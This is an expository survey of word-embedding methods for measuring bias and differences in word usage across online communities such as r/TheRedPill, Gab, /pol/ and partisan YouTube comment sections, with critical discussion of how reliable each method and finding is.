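The metrics' scales also differ too much for direct comparison. For the Google News vectors, *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) lists 0.638 for WEAT, 0.107 for RND, 0.017 for RNSB and 0.744 for ECT. Its Hindi vectors look less biased than the Google News vectors on WEAT and ECT but more biased on RND and RNSB. *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020) describes a software framework that expresses WEAT, RND and RNSB in terms of the same target and attribute lists so that users can rank models with them.

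All these measures are still in use. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applies WEAT, RND and RNSB to emoji with different skin tones, and *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026) uses a version of ECT to compare vectors before and after an attempt to remove bias. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, includes WEAT, which it describes as the most famous measure of its kind, and notes that researchers have extended it to sentences and contextual models.

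### When the lists don't fit the forum

WEAT can test only associations that somebody thought of in advance. Caliskan and colleagues took their gender word lists from psychologists' studies of the general public, and Ferrer and colleagues applied those lists to r/TheRedPill. The test of men with career and women with family was significant (p = 0.013), but the tests involving science, maths and arts were not (p = 0.411 and 0.366). On Google News all three were significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.018.

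Ferrer and colleagues conclude that any gender biases on the forum are of a particular kind, which standard word lists may not capture. This could explain why a misogynist forum appears less sexist than the news in these results. The arts list, for example, consists of words like "poetry", "symphony" and "sculpture", which a forum about sexual strategy has little reason to discuss. A high p-value may mean that the forum lacks the association, or that it uses the words too rarely to give them reliable vectors. According to *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings*, both WEAT and ECT depend heavily on the quality of the vectors, and good vectors usually require a large corpus.

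Standard lists also leave out the forum's own vocabulary. On r/TheRedPill, a "unicorn" is an ideal girlfriend who, according to the forum's glossary, doesn't exist. Ferrer and colleagues found that it was one of the seven words most biased towards women.

### Starting from the forum's own words

Ferrer and colleagues therefore kept the lists for the groups but let the model supply the attributes. Their method works as follows.

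1. Train a skip-gram model on all the forum's comments, with 200 numbers per word and a window of 4, leaving out words that occur fewer than ten times.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a centroid score and rank the words from one group to the other.
3. Use a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels words as nouns, adjectives and so on) to pick out the adjectives, and keep the most biased ones for each group, usually 300.
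4. Look up the sentiment of each adjective, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and average the results.
5. Group adjectives with similar vectors using k-means, a standard clustering method, with 15 clusters for every 100 words. This turns 300 adjectives into 45 clusters.
6. Label each cluster with its most common topic in USAS, a system that sorts English words into subject areas such as "Power, organizing". A cluster of slang that USAS doesn't recognise gets the label of the nearest cluster.
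7. Rank the labels for each group by the number of clusters that carry them.

They first tested whether a version of this method, applied to the 5,000 most biased nouns and adjectives in Google News, would recover the associations that WEAT studies had reported, and it mostly did. Labels related to careers appeared on 38 clusters for men and 24 for women, while labels related to family appeared on 19 for men and 38 for women. The evidence was much weaker for arts, with one cluster for men and four for women, and for science and maths, with a single cluster, for men.

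They then applied the method to four subreddits.

| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill | 2.8 million | 106,161 | Women and men |
| r/dating_advice | 1.4 million | 158,758 | Women and men |
| r/atheism | 8.7 million | 699,994 | Islam and Christianity |
| r/The_Donald | 13.1 million | 240,666 | White surnames and Hispanic, Asian or Russian ones |

On r/TheRedPill, the top three labels for women were anatomy, intimate relationships and judgements of appearance, which ranked 25th, 30th and 40th for men. The top label for men, "Power, organizing", ranked 61st for women, and the labels for egoism and toughness appeared only for men. Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the forum describes men by their inner qualities and women by how they look to men. Sentiment scores alone would not have shown this, because the words about women's appearance were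 strongly positive, averaging 0.475.

The individual words are weaker evidence than the labels. "Casual" occurs 6,773 times in the corpus, but "visionary" occurs 100 times and "tactician" 29 times. Two of the seven adjectives most biased towards men, "leary" and "gurian", are probably surnames, and "gurian" occurs only 16 times.

On r/dating_advice the negative words attached to men. Clusters for men included "irresponsible, erratic, unreliable, impulsive" and "narcissistic, misogynistic, egotistical, arrogant", and another consisted of the word "abusive". Judgements of appearance ranked second for men and sixth for women, and their average sentiment was negative. Ferrer and colleagues see a slight bias against men. But people often come to an advice forum because a relationship is going badly, and the same vectors could result from women describing bad boyfriends, or from unhappy men describing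 themselves. ("Miserable, depressed" was another cluster for men.)

On r/atheism, the leading labels for Islam were place names, law and order, group membership, politeness, and violence or anger. For Christianity they were religion, time (two labels), anatomy and comparison. Words under the labels for Islam include "uncivilized", "terroristic" and "oppressive", while those for Christianity include "presbyterian", "eternal" and "evolutionary". Some of this contrast may come from the word lists, since the Islam list contains "sultan", "emir" and "turban", and the Christianity list consists largely of words for doctrine and churches.

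The association between Islam and violence found among atheists on Reddit also appears in the *New York Times*. Garg and colleagues, whose religious word lists Ferrer and colleagues reused, found that words for Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words for Christianity were throughout 1988 to 2005. The gap widened after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

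Ferrer and colleagues compared Hispanic and white surnames in r/The_Donald comments from 2015 and 2016, using 20 surnames for each group. The adjectives most biased towards Hispanic surnames included "undocumented", "undeported" and "illegal", while those most biased towards white surnames included "classic", "moralistic" and "honorable". Crime was the fourth most common label for Hispanic surnames and did not appear for white ones. The average sentiment of the adjectives was −0.043 for Hispanic surnames and 0.002 for white ones (p = 0.024).

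The sentiment result is less secure than the vocabulary result. Both averages are close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. White surnames did not differ significantly from Asian or Russian ones. A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the result's p-value of 0.024 would not meet it. The Hispanic list also includes "cruz", which on a Trump forum in 2016 often meant Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the Republican nomination.

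### From biased words to biased concepts

The same team tried to fix several of these problems in a follow-up. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, acknowledge that the first method ignored how often people used a word, so some of its biases could be rare and unrepresentative. It also relied on a researcher to decide how many words to keep. The new method ranks words by salience, which combines bias with frequency:

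salience(*w*) = (1 − (*R* − 1) / (*V* − 1)) × score(*w*) / highest score

*V* is the number of words in the vocabulary and *R* is the word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most common word. For example, we can calculate salience from the first study's figures for r/TheRedPill, taking the score of "visionary" as the highest. "Tactician" has a score of 0.229 and ranks 38,426th out of 59,712 words, so its salience is 0.36 × 0.86 = 0.31. "Legendary" has a lower score, 0.183, but is more common, ranking 11,481st, so its salience is higher, at 0.81 × 0.69 = 0.56.

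The method keeps nouns and verbs as well as adjectives if their salience is at least four standard deviations above the average. On r/TheRedPill this left 216 words for women and 194 for men. The program then groups the words, trying many numbers of clusters and keeping the grouping with the clearest separation. It then runs WEAT on the clusters and drops any that do not differ significantly from the other group's.

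This last check will nearly always succeed, because it tests whether a word lies closer to the words for women, and that closeness is what put the word in a cluster for women. All the p-values that Ferrer-Aran and colleagues report for the subreddits are significant.

The results resemble the first study's. On r/TheRedPill, 26% of the clusters for women were about relationships, mostly sexual ones, and 12% were about clothes or appearance. A third of the clusters for men were personal names, 16% were about power, and roughly a quarter were about warfare, violence or crime. The words "trump" and "obama" fell into the same cluster, presumably because members mention both as examples of powerful men. On r/atheism, 21% of the clusters for Islam were about warfare, 14% were about violence or anger, and 10% were about crime. Almost half of the clusters for Christianity were about religion itself.

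The clusters from r/atheism still need a lot of interpretation, as the names in them show. One cluster for Islam contains "ayaan", "hirsi" and "ali", the names of Ayaan Hirsi Ali, an activist known for criticising Islam. Her name lies close to words for Islam because she talks about it. Another contains "omar", "sheikh" and "ahmed", which probably refer to a militant convicted of kidnapping Western tourists in India. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues suggest that the forum discusses Islam through people and news events, and Christianity through theology. They describe the clusters about violence as a sign of anti-Muslim sentiment that needs confirming by reading the comments.

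The follow-up also found that words about physical appearance were strongly biased towards women in the Google News model. This association was stronger than the ones with family and arts that earlier researchers had tested, and Ferrer-Aran and colleagues say no one had tested for it before. Lists written in advance can therefore miss important associations even in a general model.

### How well the method holds up

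Word vectors change somewhat with each training run, especially when the corpus is small. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) trained three sets of vectors with each of several methods and ran WEAT on all of them. The results varied most for word2vec, the method used to train all the subreddit models here.

Ferrer and colleagues tested for this by training ten more models of r/TheRedPill, each on a random half of the comments. The most common labels for women and men kept similar relative ranks. The follow-up used four half-sample models for each of its two subreddits. On r/TheRedPill, the labels from these models had an average overlap of 0.83 with the original labels, for both women and men. The overlap is the number of shared labels divided by the size of the smaller set. In every model, the labels for women overlapped little with those for men.

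Changing the settings had modest effects. Of the training settings, cutting the vectors to 100 numbers made the most difference, while longer training and slightly different window sizes made little. Raising the minimum number of times a word had to occur from 10 to 1,000 reduced the number of adjectives from 3,329 to 548. Thirteen of the 20 leading labels remained, and 11 of those were still biased in the same direction.

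The half-sample test does not really show that members broadly share the biases, although Ferrer and colleagues also draw that conclusion from it. They sampled comments rather than people, so a member who wrote 1,000 comments would have about 500 in each half. Leaving out a random half of the members would better test whether a few prolific members produce the associations.

Stable labels can also be wrong, because the same tools make the same mistakes in every model. Ferrer and colleagues labelled the words in 100 r/TheRedPill comments by hand and found that the tagger agreed with them on 81% of nouns but only 71% of adjectives. Another popular tagger did worse. Some of these errors appear in the results. The word listed as the adjective most biased towards women on r/TheRedPill is "Bumble", a dating app, and the one listed as most biased towards men on r/dating_advice is "molest", a verb.

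The sentiment scores have a similar weakness. The program looks up each word without the sentence around it, so it misses sarcasm and meanings specific to a forum. On r/TheRedPill, the cluster around "casual" gets a positive score, although members use its words mainly to discuss sleeping with as many women as possible.

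## Comparing a community's model with a general one

To find out what is particular to a community, researchers compare its model with another one, because the community's association scores alone do not show how unusual it is. The r/TheRedPill model links women with physical appearance, for example, but so does the Google News model. The numbers in separately trained models are not directly comparable, but lists of a word's nearest neighbours are.

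### Counting shared neighbours

Neighbour overlap is the number of words that appear among a word's *k* nearest neighbours in both models. Here is an invented example with *k* = 5.

| Word | Nearest words, forum A | Nearest words, forum B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuesday | monday, wednesday, thursday, friday, weekend | monday, wednesday, thursday, friday, yesterday | 4 |
| liberal | humanities, undergraduate, progressive, classics, vocational | leftist, progressive, democrat, socialist, conservative | 1 |

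The forums use "tuesday" in much the same way but "liberal" quite differently. The method doesn't require aligning the models by rotating one onto the other, because each list depends only on the angles between vectors within one model, and rotation doesn't change those angles.

The count depends on how researchers prepare the text. If they had kept capital letters when training forum B's model, its neighbours for Tuesday would include "Monday" and "Wednesday" instead of "monday" and "wednesday". The overlap would then fall from 4 to 0, even though both forums used the word in the same way.

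The overlap also depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists of *k* words from the same vocabulary of *V* words share *k*²/*V* words on average. With *k* = 100 and *V* = 10,000, that is one word. An overlap of 60 is therefore far above chance, and an overlap of 0 is about what two unrelated words would have.

Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) developed neighbour overlap into a general method in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*. They rank all the words two corpora share, starting with the smallest overlap, and use 1,000 neighbours because long lists vary less between training runs. In their tests, the ranking became substantially more stable from about 250 neighbours upwards. When they compared tweets by younger and older celebrities, "dem" was close to "dese", "dey" and "them" for the younger group and to "democrats" and "primaries"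 for the older group.

Gonen and colleagues tried their method on nine pairs of corpora, each drawn from one kind of source. Eight pairs were tweets and one was fiction from 1900 and 1990. They warn that the method needs good vectors, and therefore a fairly large corpus, and that it only produces candidates for a person to check. Comparing a forum with a newspaper archive is a harder test, because the two differ in many ways besides what their writers mean by a word.

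### Gab and Google News

In 2019, McIlroy-Young and Anderson compared a word2vec model trained on all their Gab posts with the Google News model. They used analogy tests to choose the Gab model's settings. They then took the words found in both models, kept the 10,000 most frequent on Gab, and counted how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours the two models shared.

The words that shared the most neighbours were everyday ones: "smartest" (68), "harder" (66), "grandmother" (61), "husband" (60) and "two" (59). McIlroy-Young and Anderson also list 15 words with no shared neighbours: "rt", "donald", "q", "isis", "dem", "maga", "iq", "brennan", "dc", "tucker", "peter", "anon", "fox", "julian" and "crypto". They conclude that these words have completely different meanings in the two corpora, and that nearly all of them are political and fit alt-right topics.

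The order of the list may make it look more political than it otherwise would. All 15 words tie at zero and are listed from most to least over-represented on Gab compared with ordinary web text. McIlroy-Young and Anderson don't report how many other words scored zero. If there were hundreds, the top 15 would still be the topics Gab users favour most, whatever the rest were.

### Capital letters, names and dates

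The Google News model is case-sensitive. A sample search on Google's *word2vec* page lists "Yangtze_River" and "Yangtze_river" separately, with different scores. At least eight of the 15 words with no overlap ("donald", "isis", "iq", "brennan", "dc", "tucker", "peter" and "julian") are names or abbreviations that a newspaper would capitalise, and a lower-case "fox" in a newspaper is usually an animal. If McIlroy-Young and Anderson looked up the lower-case forms, they compared Gab's usual spelling of "donald" with one that is rare in the news and probably comes from typing errors and web addresses.

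The researchers do not explain how they handled capitals, and their results give mixed evidence. Their list of the news model's neighbours for "jew" includes "orthodox_jew" twice, with similarities of 0.62 and 0.59. These are presumably two entries that differ only in their capitals, which means the researchers converted at least the printed list to lowercase. The list doesn't show which form of "jew" they looked up, or whether they merged such entries before counting. The proper name "oklahoma" has an overlap of 57, so capitals did not ruin the comparison for every name. This is weak reassurance, because the news model may place lowercase "oklahoma" near other lowercase state names, which would match Gab's.

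Names could score zero even when capitalised correctly. A news archive mentions thousands of people called Peter, so the word's neighbours are likely to be other first names. On Gab in 2018, many mentions were probably of Peter Strzok, an FBI agent whom Trump's supporters accused of bias. "Julian" probably meant Julian Assange, whose surname is the second most over-represented word on Gab in the same study. The scores would reflect a real difference in whom people talked about, but "Peter" does not have a different meaning on Gab.

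The two corpora also come from different periods. Google published its vectors in 2013, and the Gab posts run from August 2016 to October 2018. "Maga" comes from Trump's 2016 campaign slogan, and "q" from the QAnon conspiracy theory, which began in 2017. "Crypto" had by then come to mean digital currency. A newspaper from 2018 would also have used these words in their newer senses, so comparing Gab with the older Google News text can't show whether Gab's usage was unusual for its time.

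The two vocabularies also contain different kinds of entries. Google joined common phrases into single entries, so the news model's neighbours for "jew" include "self_hating_jew" and "sephardic_jew". Four of the 15 news neighbours that McIlroy-Young and Anderson list are phrases like these, while all 15 from Gab are single words. If the Gab model had no phrases, those four could never appear among its neighbours. The news model also has its own training settings. Cultural Cartography's documentation page *vecs cbow300 googlenews* quotes Tomas Mikolov, one of word2vec's inventors, as saying that he trained it with CBOW, a window of 5 and a minimum of ten occurrences.

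Case sensitivity can also be a problem in newer models. GDELT Project's *A Template for Visually Comparing Embedding Models* found it in a multilingual model that represents a whole sentence as one vector.

McIlroy-Young and Anderson checked only their word-frequency result against a second baseline. Compared with web pages from 2006, the most over-represented word on Gab was "twitter", a site launched that year. Compared with Reddit comments from November 2017, the most over-represented words included "parkland", "moslem" and "declassify". They describe the two results as similar. The Reddit comparison removes the most obvious effect of the date, but even a gap of a few months affects the results, since the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, took place in February 2018. They did not train a Reddit model and repeat the neighbour comparison, which would have shown how many of the zeros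 came from using old news as the baseline.

The finding about "jew" holds up better. The nearest word on Gab is an antisemitic slur (similarity 0.81), and the list also contains another antisemitic slur, slurs for Black and gay people, "shill", "nazi" and "parasite". In the news model, the nearest words are "jews" (0.72) and "jewish" (0.64), and the list includes "rabbi" and "judaism" along with a few derogatory terms. The two lists of 15 words share only four. Differences in capitalization or dates between the corpora would not put a slur at the top of Gab's list. But newspaper editors remove slurs, so this comparison can't show whether Gab was worse than other unedited sites.

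### The words around "jew" on /pol/ and Gab

Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism*, studied two such places over nearly the same period, so their results help answer that question. They trained one model on 67.4 million posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, from July 2016 to January 2018, and another on 35.5 million Gab posts, from August 2016 to January 2018. That is 5 million more Gab posts than McIlroy-Young and Anderson collected over a longer period, so the two teams either missed different posts or counted them differently. Zannettou, Finkelstein and colleagues removed stop words from both corpora and reduced each word to its stem, so "gentile" and "gentiles" both became "gentil". They used CBOW with a window of 7 and left out words that occurred fewer than 500 times.

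Eight of the ten nearest neighbours of "jew" are the same in both models, including "jewish", "zionist" and an antisemitic slur with a similarity of 0.78 on both sites. The nearest word on /pol/, at 0.80, is "jew" inside triple parentheses, which antisemites put around names to suggest a secret Jewish conspiracy. On Gab the same form is seventh, at 0.70. By this measure, Gab's use of the word was typical of the far-right internet at the time.

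The two teams' models of Gab overlap only partly. Of the ten nearest words in Zannettou and colleagues' model, only five are among the 15 nearest in McIlroy-Young and Anderson's. The slur at the top of McIlroy-Young and Anderson's list is second in Zannettou and colleagues', but "nazi", "parasite" and the slurs for other groups are missing from the latter. Some of the difference between published lists therefore comes from how researchers collected and prepared the posts.

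Zannettou and colleagues drew a graph of the /pol/ model's vocabulary. They linked two words if their similarity was at least 0.6, which only 0.2% of all pairs reach, and kept every word within two links of "jew". A program then divided the graph into groups of closely linked words. The researchers interpreted one group as portraying Jews as morally corrupt and another as portraying them as powerful conspirators. The second group connects old claims about Jewish political power with slurs against Israel and Zionists. They described the other three as concerning Jewish ethnic identity, mystical lore and religion.

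One of Zannettou and colleagues' team also labelled 100 random posts containing "jew" from each site, and judged 42% hateful on both. The figures for "white" were lower, at 33% on /pol/ and 27% on Gab, partly because the word often came from "White House". So a word can have slurs as its nearest neighbours while most of the posts that contain it are not hateful, at least in one reader's judgement. This is possible because similarity reflects shared contexts. Posts about Jews may mention Israel, banks and the media whether or not they use slurs.

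### Following a board through the pandemic

A single model of a forum averages over years of posts. If researchers train a separate model for each week or month, they can use the forum's own past as the baseline.

In *Go eat a bat, Chang!*, Tahmasbi, Schild and colleagues (2020) compared word embeddings from /pol/ and Twitter at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected 16.8 million /pol/ posts and 222 million English-language tweets from 28 October 2019 to 22 March 2020, and trained a skip-gram model for each site in each of the 21 weeks. For each site, they also trained one model on posts from the whole period and one on posts from July 2016 to the start of November 2019.

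In the first week, the neighbours of "chinese" on /pol/ were mostly other Asian peoples and places, such as "han", "tibetans" and "japan", although two forms of an anti-Chinese slur were among the top eight. By the last week, one form had moved from eighth to second, and its similarity had risen from 0.62 to 0.73. The nearest words to "virus" changed from "infectious", "viruses" and "infects" to a set including "bioengineered" and "covid". The table shows how many of the 20 nearest words from the first week were still among the nearest 20 in the last.

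| Word | /pol/ | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| china | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| chinese | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| virus | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The change was at least as large on Twitter as on /pol/. Tahmasbi and colleagues also found that the similarity between "chinese" and the slur rose more on Twitter. They take this as a sign that the pandemic increased anti-Chinese content more on Twitter than on /pol/.

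These overlaps probably exaggerate the change. A week of /pol/ contains about 800,000 posts, which gives the model few examples of less common words. In the first week, the 20 nearest words to "virus" on /pol/ included "drawings", "carnage" and "abduction", which suggests that the word's vector was unreliable. Comparing two ordinary weeks from late 2019 would show how much the lists normally vary.

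The week-by-week trend is better evidence, because random variation between models would not produce a lasting rise on both sites at the same time. On both sites, the similarity between "chinese" and "virus" was below 0.5 in the early weeks and mostly above it after 19 January 2020, a few days before the Chinese government locked down Wuhan. In the last week it was over 0.6.

It is less clear how much the rise reflects prejudice. The outbreak began in China, so "chinese" and "virus" probably moved closer together in careful news reports too. Some of the vocabulary also came from people who objected to the hostility. In the last Twitter model, "scapegoa", a cut-off form of "scapegoat", is near "chinese", and the model's graph includes "racistinchief", which critics of Trump used after he called the disease the "Chinese Virus". A few people can also strongly affect a small weekly model. "Childkiller"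 was among the nearest words to "china" on /pol/ in the last week because one very active user kept posting the same sentence.

Tahmasbi and colleagues used the model of older posts to identify new vocabulary. For each week, they selected words that had not appeared in the older model or in an earlier week and whose similarity to "chinese" was at least 0.5. They found 50 on /pol/ and 713 on Twitter. "Batsoup", "biolab" and "biowarfare" appeared on /pol/ in late January 2020. On Twitter, many of the new words from November 2019 were about the protests in Hong Kong, so the method also finds words unrelated to hostility towards Chinese people.

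### The longer record on /pol/ and Reddit

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online*, extended the record to nearly five years. They collected 206 million posts from /pol/ and 8.1 billion from Reddit, dated mid-2016 to March 2021, and trained 57 monthly models for each platform. They then aligned each monthly model with the Google News model and measured how similar each word's vectors were in the two models.

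Shen and colleagues count the pandemic as starting on 4 January 2020. On /pol/, the average similarity between the forum's "china" and the news model's fell from 0.25 before that date to 0.18 after it, and the similarity for "chinese" fell from 0.46 to 0.39. They contrast these drops with the figures for "america", which barely changed (0.30 to 0.29), and "jew", which rose (0.29 to 0.33). But "hk", which they also treat as more stable, fell from 0.28 to 0.22, almost as much as "china".

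Capitalization may also be a problem here. Shen and colleagues converted the posts to lowercase, but they do not state which form of each word they looked up in the news model. In edited news, lowercase "china" usually means porcelain. If they used that entry, they compared /pol/'s word for the country with the news model's word for porcelain, which could explain why the score for "china" was so much lower than the score for "chinese" even before the pandemic. The fall from 0.25 to 0.18 would still show that usage changed, but not that it moved away from how journalists wrote about the country.

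Shen and colleagues' other results do not depend on the news model. They examined the words nearest to "china" in seven months when people mentioned China often. On /pol/, these words followed the news, from "taiwan" in late 2016 to North Korea in 2017 and Hong Kong in October 2019. In January 2020 they included "quarantine", "outbreak" and anti-Chinese slurs. By January 2021 "china" had moved partway back toward its earlier position. On Reddit, the nearest words changed from places such as "taiwan" and "tibet" to words such as "tariff" and "virus", and Shen and colleagues saw no slurs among them.

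Counts of the slurs support the same conclusion. /pol/ users wrote the singular form of one anti-Chinese slur about 30% as often as "chinese" before the pandemic and about 42% as often during it. For the plural, the figure rose from about 43% to about 53%. A contemptuous term for Chinese Communists became 5.2 times as frequent on /pol/ and about 1.4 times as frequent on Reddit. Reddit banned hate speech in June 2020, so moderation accounts for some of the difference between the sites in the later months.

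### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can use the same general model as a baseline for different communities. For example, they can compare Gab in 2018 and /pol/ in 2021 with the same Google News vectors, without training a second model. Those vectors were trained on 100 billion words, so noise affects them less than it affects a forum's model. Comparison with a general model can also reveal what two forums have in common. Gab's antisemitic use of "jew" would look unremarkable if researchers compared it only with /pol/'s.

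For most questions about a particular community, another community from the same period is a better baseline than a general model. Its members react to the same events and write just as informally, and researchers can prepare both corpora and train both models in the same way. Events, spelling and software then explain less of any difference between the models. For example, users of both /pol/ and Reddit discussed a virus from China in early 2020, but anti-Chinese slurs were among the nearest words to "china" only on /pol/. Comparing /pol/ with a model trained on news from before 2013 could not have separated the effect of the pandemic from the hostility of the board.

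## Comparing political communities with each other

Political forums on opposite sides make good baselines for each other because their members argue about the same elections, laws and politicians. Researchers first have to decide which forums belong to which side, and then make the embedding models trained on each side comparable.

### Sorting forums into left and right

Most researchers infer a forum's politics from what it calls itself. They treat r/democrats as left-wing and r/Conservative as right-wing, and assume that most people who post there share the forum's politics. This works for openly partisan forums, but it can't place a city's subreddit politically, and it doesn't account for visitors who come to argue.

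*Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2021) places subreddits on a left–right line according to who comments in them, without using the text of the comments. From 5.1 billion Reddit comments by 34.7 million people, Waller and Anderson gave each of the 10,006 largest subreddits a vector of 150 numbers, much as word2vec does for words. Subreddits with similar commenters have similar vectors. To define the left–right line, Waller and Anderson took the difference between the vectors for r/democrats and r/Conservative, found nine other pairs of closely related subreddits that differ in nearly the same direction, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters, and averaged the ten differences. Each subreddit's score is its position along that line.

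The scores correlated strongly (0.92) with the affiliations that political subreddits state in their descriptions. The correlation between the scores of cities' subreddits and the Republican margin in 2016 was weaker, at 0.39. The scores reflect a forum's members rather than its subject. r/LesbianGamers scores well to the left, although it is hardly political, because its members resemble those of left-wing subreddits. Since the scores don't depend on wording, a researcher can use them to choose two sides and then compare their language without circularity.

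Waller and Anderson also found that political discussion on Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 election, mainly because new and newly political users joined. Individual users rarely moved towards the extremes. If the language of two sides diverges after 2016, this may be because different people are writing, not because individuals changed how they use words.

### Why separately trained models don't line up

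Word2vec and GloVe adjust vectors until their dot products fit the corpus. Rotating every vector in a model by the same angle leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the rotated model fits the corpus equally well. The random starting values determine which of these equivalent models training produces.

| Word | Republican forum | Democratic forum, as trained | Democratic forum, rotated | Cosine across forums, before and after |
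|---|---|---|---|---|
| monday | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, then 1 |
| grape | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, then 1 |
| republican | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1, then 0 |

The Democratic model came out a quarter turn away from the other one, so before the rotation the forums seem to use "republican" identically and "monday" in unrelated ways. Undoing the turn makes "monday" and "grape" each match across the two models, and shows that the forums use "republican" in unrelated ways.

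Real models have hundreds of numbers per word, and no rotation makes them match exactly. Procrustes analysis finds the best one. Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectograms*, set out the method, which Schönemann solved in 1966. Put the two models in tables *E*₁ and *E*₂, with one row per word in the same order, and find the table *W* that minimises

|*E*₁ − *E*₂*W*|², subject to *WW*ᵀ = *I*

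The first part adds up the squared differences between the two models' numbers. The condition limits *W* to rotations and mirror images. To solve it, multiply the two tables and split the result by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

*E*₂ᵀ*E*₁ = *USV*ᵀ, and then *W* = *UV*ᵀ

Dropping the stretch *S* leaves only the rotation. Without the orthogonality condition, *W* could fit more closely by squashing the Democratic forum's space, but this would change how similar the forum's words are to one another. The condition keeps the dot products between those words the same, because *E*₂*W*(*E*₂*W*)ᵀ = *E*₂*E*₂ᵀ.

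Researchers must also choose anchors, the words that the rotation should bring together. The anchors in the example were "Monday" and "grape". If "republican" had also been an anchor, the best rotation would have brought its vectors closer together, and the measured difference would have been smaller. Some researchers therefore use only stop words, which should be politically neutral. Enggaard and colleagues use every shared word to avoid assuming in advance which words the forums use in the same way.

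Milbauer, Mathew and Evans (2021) tested three ways of fitting one embedding space to another in *Aligning Multidimensional Worldviews and Discovering Ideological Differences*. They trained skip-gram models on more than a billion comments from 32 large subreddits, dated 2016 to 2019. The table gives the percentage of words in the 2016 models whose closest match in the other space after alignment was the same word.

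| Method | 1,000 anchors | 5,000 anchors | All shared words (about 30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (any linear map) | 66 | 69 | 69 |
| MultiCCA (maps that maximise correlation) | 62 | 70 | 73 |
| Rotation only | 48 | 52 | 50 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Milbauer and colleagues tested the first two methods against a space shared by all the subreddits and the third between pairs of subreddits. They also warn against choosing the most accurate method, because they want to study the words that fail to match, and a flexible map can hide a real disagreement by matching those words anyway.

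Their maps are especially practical for comparing many communities, because a researcher can align each subreddit with one large one, r/AskReddit, and then map between any two through it. For 32 subreddits, this takes 31 alignments instead of 496.

### Translating between two sides

Mikolov and colleagues originally aligned embedding spaces to translate between languages such as English and Spanish. *We Don't Speak the Same Language* (KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to two political audiences that both write in English. The dataset contains 86.6 million YouTube comments by 6.5 million people on videos from January 2014 to July 2020 by four American news networks: CNN, MSNBC, Fox News and the smaller, conservative One America News Network (OANN). The main analysis used the 51 million comments that were not replies.

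1. Cut the networks' corpora to the same number of words.
2. Train a skip-gram model on each, using fastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns from parts of words.
3. Rotate one model onto the other, with stop words as anchors.
4. Take the 5,000 most frequent words in the combined text, apart from stop words, and find each one's nearest neighbour in the other model.

A word "mistranslates" if its nearest neighbour in the other community's embedding space is a different word. In translation from the 2020 CNN comments to the Fox comments, 90.2% of the words translated to themselves and about 490 mistranslated.

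| CNN comments | Fox News comments | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| democrats | republicans | Each audience praises its own party |
| tapper | hannity | Each praises its own network's presenter |
| kkk | blm | Each condemns a different group in the same words |
| solar | fossil | Each favours a different source of energy |
| mueller | muller | Spelling |
| lmao | lol | Synonyms |

Mistranslations arise in two ways. Sometimes the two audiences make similar remarks about different things. For example, commenters on CNN videos called the Ku Klux Klan a hate group, and commenters on Fox videos said the same of Black Lives Matter. In other cases, the audiences use different words for the same thing, so "Pelosi" translated to an insulting misspelling of Nancy Pelosi's name. The method also works on phrases, and "black lives matter" in the CNN comments translated to "all lives matter" in the Fox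 comments.

Some of the pairs are not political. In a random sample of 100 mistranslations, 23 were near-synonyms and three were spelling errors. The list is mainly useful for reducing millions of comments to a few hundred word pairs that a person can check.

The percentages are much less reliable than the pairs. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison after cutting every corpus to the size of OANN's, and again after assigning each user to the network whose videos they commented on most.

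| Direction of translation | Main comparison | Cut to OANN's size | Users assigned to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to MSNBC | 94.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| CNN to Fox News | 90.2% | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| Fox News to MSNBC | 88.7% | 53.2% | 77.2% |

Using less text lowered the similarity between CNN and Fox by 29 points, although the audiences were the same. A figure of 90% therefore means little by itself, and figures from different years or studies are not comparable unless the corpora are the same size. The order of the networks is more stable. Fox and MSNBC are furthest apart in all three columns, but CNN is closer to MSNBC in the first two and closer to Fox in the third. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that assigning users splits the liberal audience between two networks, which shifts CNN to the right.

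It's also unclear how far CNN's comments represent liberals. After 2017, CNN's videos drew a larger share of dislikes than the other networks' videos, which suggests that many viewers were opponents. Replies make the sides harder to distinguish because they often contradict the comment above them. Including replies raised the 2019 Fox-to-MSNBC similarity from 86.1% to 90.4%.

OANN's comments were closest to Fox's, and "mask" in the Fox comments translated to "muzzle" in OANN's. *Exploring Polarization of Users Behavior on Twitter* (2021) applied the same procedure to opposing groups of Twitter users during the 2019 protests in South America and found that the groups differed mainly in words about ideology, politics and the protests.

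Milbauer and colleagues object to treating all such differences as differences between left and right. The subreddits they study differ in many ways. One of their word pairs, which Enggaard and colleagues quote, is "son" on r/AskMen and "daughter" on r/AskWomen. Men presumably write about sons much as women write about daughters, and nothing about the pair suggests hostility. Milbauer and colleagues also found that r/politics and r/The_Donald, which they expected to disagree strongly, discuss a very similar mix of topics.

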